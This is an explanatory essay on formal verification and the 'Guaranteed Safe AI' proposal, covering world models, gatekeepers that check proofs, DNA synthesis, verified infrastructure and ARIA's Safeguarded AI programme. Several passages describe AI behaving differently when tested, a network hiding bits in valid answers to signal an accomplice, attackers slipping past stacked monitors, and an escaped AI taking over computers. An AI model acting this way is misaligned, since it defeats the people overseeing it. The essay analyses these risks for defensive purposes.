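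Tests of C compilers had shown a similar pattern in 2011, when Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs and found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, they found wrong translations in an early stage that nobody had verified. Another error arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. After the developers fixed these errors, tests using six years of processor time found no further wrong translations.

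Both studies found errors only in layers that the proofs assumed were correct, and none in the proved parts. Three research systems and one compiler are a small sample, but testers can use the pattern to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for the boundaries of verified code that could automatically find 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### Two gaps

If the kernel, compiler and hardware work correctly, a proof shows that the implementation meets its specification. The system can still be unsafe if the model of the environment is wrong or the formula leaves out something that matters.

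A program might check a typed password by comparing it with the stored one letter by letter and stopping at the first mismatch. We can prove that it accepts only the right password. But it takes slightly longer for each correct letter, so an attacker who measures the time can find the letters one by one. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The proof is still valid, because the specification covers only the program's answer, not its running time. Security engineers call such a leak a side channel.

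Dougherty argues that the gap between world and specification does more harm than the gap between specification and implementation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) describes a longer series of steps, from the properties people care about to a specification, an implementation and reality, with a substantial difficulty at every step. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing tool that checks properties directly on the running program, without a specification.

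Judging by the vericoding results, language models are making it easier to close the gap between specification and implementation, but someone still has to decide what the specification should contain. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) expects that as proofs scale up, trust will concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will then have to understand and audit.

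### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known proposal for using proofs on advanced AI treats both gaps as part of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, such as a checkable proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

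The tank's shield has all three components. Its world model is the rules for the valve and the water, its specification is the limit of 100, and its verifier is the procedure that eliminates lost states, with its proof. Without a world model, one could verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as the leaf theorem's limit on orders, not outcomes such as an overflow.

Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct as the computation continues. They would like public deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable.

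Advocates of safety proofs argue that tests alone are not enough. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only there. Even if it behaves the same way in tests as in use, testing takes a lot of data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Ruling out this rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and the result still applies only if traffic stays the same.

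They cite civil engineering as the example to follow. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but bridge builders also relied on safety margins and inspections, and they had no proof that any particular bridge would stand.

### Can a model cover the world?

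Andrew Dickson objects that any such guarantee applies only to a simplified picture of the world. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander verified that its onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that a detailed model would need detailed data about the starting state, which may be impossible to collect.

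*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. It should be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The tank's model overapproximates the users' behavior by assuming only that they never draw a negative amount. The starting state doesn't have to be exact either, since the shield works from any of its 298 states.

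An overapproximation can be sound and still useless. If a model allows rain at every step, no shield for the tank exists. If a model allows other drivers to do anything, no action by a self-driving car is safe. Engineers have to exclude some possibilities to get a useful guarantee, and each exclusion is a claim about the world that could be false. A critic in the discussion of Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative overapproximations are feasible. They are clearly feasible for the tank and the train, at least under stated assumptions, but nobody has shown one for a city or an economy.

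Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a cautious backup if the observations depart from the model. The same critic likes this idea but thinks a true guarantee would make it pointless. This objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks that. The weakness of monitoring, as with the tank's model monitor, is that the warning can come too late.

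The two sides disagree less than they seem to about where the method applies. Ammann recommends it for scientifically well-understood fields where small changes don't quickly grow into large ones, such as power grids and supply chains. Ammann considers it unpromising for making chatbots safe and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

### The DNA synthesiser

Machines that make DNA to order are a concrete example of the dispute. In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should operate only with a proof of safety, so that nobody could use AI to produce a deadly virus. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know enough to say which DNA is safe for humans, and describes the proposal as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body.

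Supporters answer that the machine wouldn't have to judge safety. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is a realistic theorem, much like the one about LeanGuard, but it leaves the biological judgment to the board. It also wouldn't stop someone from ordering several approved fragments and joining them into something the board never approved, unless the specification covered combinations.

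Ammann suggests that the proof could cover some biology without simulating a human body. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect a human. The test is deliberately too strict and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good example of overapproximation, because it replaces one impossible prediction with many smaller ones. Each small prediction still needs a reliable model of how two proteins interact. The test also covers only one kind of harm, so a gene that makes a dangerous bacterium resistant to antibiotics would pass. The wider plan adds a store of matching antibodies and constant monitoring for threats. Ammann presents this plan as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities.

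### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can handle, and the evidence in earlier sections supports this. Hatfield-Dodds adds that conclusions are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. That goes too far for small controllers, where such conclusions can still hold if the rounding error has a proved limit and the proof leaves enough margin to cover it.

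Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly concede the point about large networks and propose a gatekeeper instead. The network's internal computation is unrestricted, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. As with a shield, this requires no proof about the network's weights.

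But the network might hide something harmful in a correct solution. Suppose a delivery company accepts any schedule that meets its rules, and 1,023 schedules do. Counting a refusal to answer, the network has 1,024 possible responses, so it can send 10 bits to an accomplice who sees the schedule. Ammann would therefore ask for a proof that the solution is unique. The network could then only give that solution or decline, so it could send at most one bit. The tank's complete specification, to place the largest safe order, has only one solution.

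This defence works only for problems with one right answer. For other problems, Ammann would limit the number of bits, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Bits also add up, so a system that answers a thousand questions can pass on a thousand bits even if every solution is unique.

Ammann limits the proposal to AI that could greatly help people cause large-scale harm, or could copy itself onto other computers, but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do that might find an effect that no world model includes.

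### Specifications that miss the point

A gatekeeper can enforce only the specification it has. Dougherty argues that the languages with good tools can't express what people care about most. As a step towards verifying properties such as honesty, Dougherty spent almost a week looking for a way to verify that a network had learned particular concepts. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that they match reality, and would rather list specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

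Ammann answers that the specification can describe which states a system must avoid without capturing human values, and a separate requirement can define a good result. One design, black-box simplex, doesn't even need a general definition of safety. It lets a capable controller act as long as a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. The slow valve's shield used the same idea when it allowed an order of 10 only while closing the valve could still prevent an overflow.

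This reply works when people can list the unacceptable states and a backup exists. Both conditions hold for a tank and plausibly for a power grid. For a system that gives advice, nobody has a list of unacceptable effects on the reader, and no backup can undo the effect of advice the reader has already seen.

Another advantage of explicit specifications, which Ammann emphasises, is that outsiders can read them and object, whereas the effect of written principles on a trained network is hard to determine. Listing threats is a natural first step towards writing a specification, so Hatfield-Dodds's alternative differs partly in how far it formalises the result.

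Even with a good specification, the proof has to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a device is the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or backdoors. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular file, much as Vehicle's fingerprint ties a proof to a network. Ammann acknowledges that one must also trust that the hardware has no hidden changes.

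### Would anyone use it?

A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it. Some advocates of verification want AI to serve as a tool that produces verified solutions and cannot act by itself. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable, because someone can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, carries it out, and repeats. Hatfield-Dodds also expects explicitly written software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

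Supporters reply that they want to keep machine learning and control only what its results can do. In principle, this answers the point about performance, though LeanGuard's low success rate on legitimate tasks in one benchmark shows how much useful work a strict rule can prevent. The reply doesn't answer the point about the loop, because a proof can't force anyone to install the gatekeeper. That would take laws, agreements between companies, or control over the hardware.

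Dougherty similarly argues that proofs are slow and expensive for companies, so engineers who write them hold up colleagues who want to release a product, and investors may press for those engineers to be fired. Better AI provers weaken this argument. Ammann noted in 2025 that the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. Dickson thinks this progress helps with the wrong part of the job, because modelling and specification are harder than proving, and thinks AI that can model and specify well may arrive too late. Ammann expects narrower assistants to help sooner by suggesting parts of a model and producing examples that reveal mistakes in it, while people keep the final decision.

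Supporters of such proofs sometimes reply that a complex system without a proof almost certainly has weaknesses, and that a sufficiently capable AI will find them. This is a strong reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the necessary models in time.

### Verified infrastructure around a model

Dougherty rejects proofs as a way to make AI do what people intend, but is much more positive about proofs for the ordinary software around a neural network. In the discussion below the post, Dougherty suggests treating learned components as an attack surface (the part of a system where an attacker can get in), keeping that surface as small as possible, and applying every available verification method to the components that aren't learned.

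Some people who work on verification have expanded this into a broader plan. They would verify the programs on which other defences depend, such as SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, and the software that protects web traffic. They would also verify critical infrastructure such as the power grid. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would then have fewer computers it could take over. They would also put a gatekeeper at the boundary around the model, which would run code the model writes only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification written by people.

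In 2026, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. These disclosures made the case for this plan more pressing.

Verifying the target is also much easier than verifying the attacker. Proving that an agent's code can't damage any other computer would require a model of all the software on the internet, including its undiscovered bugs. But a proof that one server can't be taken over through its network connection needs only a model of that server and the messages it can receive. Most of this is software, so the gap between the specification and the real system is comparatively small.

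Ammann agrees that this would be valuable even if Guaranteed Safe AI never reached physical systems. Precedents for verified software on this scale include seL4, a small operating-system core with a full proof, and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann also argues that proofs favour defenders, because a tool that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, while a proof that a kind of bug is absent helps only the software's owner.

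They differ in how much they expect from verified software. Ammann suggests that it could end the contest between attackers and defenders. Supporters of the broader plan see it as one of several layers of defence, because side channels and mistaken specifications remain. The failures of verified software support the more modest view.

How much safety a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same harmful actions as the other layers. Suppose a gatekeeper misses 1 per cent of harmful actions and a separate monitor misses 5 per cent. If their failures are independent, both miss only 0.05 per cent. If every harmful action that gets past the gatekeeper also gets past the monitor, the monitor adds nothing and 1 per cent still get through. An intelligent attacker would look for actions that get past both. Proofs can help because they fail for different reasons than a trained monitor does, but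 this does not guarantee that the failures are independent, so the rates cannot simply be multiplied.

Verified infrastructure also does not prevent harm that an agent can do using only the access it was given. Even a mail server with no bugs will deliver a fraudulent email from an agent that has permission to send email.

### What the British programme now funds

The largest project described here to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

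*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications by April 2025. One of the two Oxford projects planned to use many learning agents to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted such methods because the methods lacked safety guarantees. The other project aimed to use probabilistic models to analyse AI systems for business processes.

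In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme, as the programme's director recalled in an interview with ARIA (2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to general verification tools, because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected. ARIA later announced in *Safeguarded AI* that the physical applications would have no second phase. Existing projects could finish, but new ones would focus on cybersecurity.

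The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. One planned component is a database that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof. Other work is on a common mathematical language for very different kinds of systems, and on ways for people to review specifications when they can't read everything the agents produce.

ARIA gives two reasons for the change that bear on the dispute. Ammann writes in the 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and ARIA says that events have disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. These reasons support the critics' doubts about whether developers would adopt gatekeepers, though neither shows that gatekeepers can't work. The programme has also moved towards the kind of infrastructure work that many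 critics recommend.

Its published results are still early. ARIA highlights a project on medicine supply, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models, and is now working with companies to test applications. This is useful preparation, but it does not yet provide a guarantee for a system in use.

A funding call that closed in July 2026 had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation. The second track matters because attackers can exploit weaknesses outside the specification, which proof checkers don't examine. According to ARIA's funding page, a further call accepts proposals at any time and will support a small number of projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
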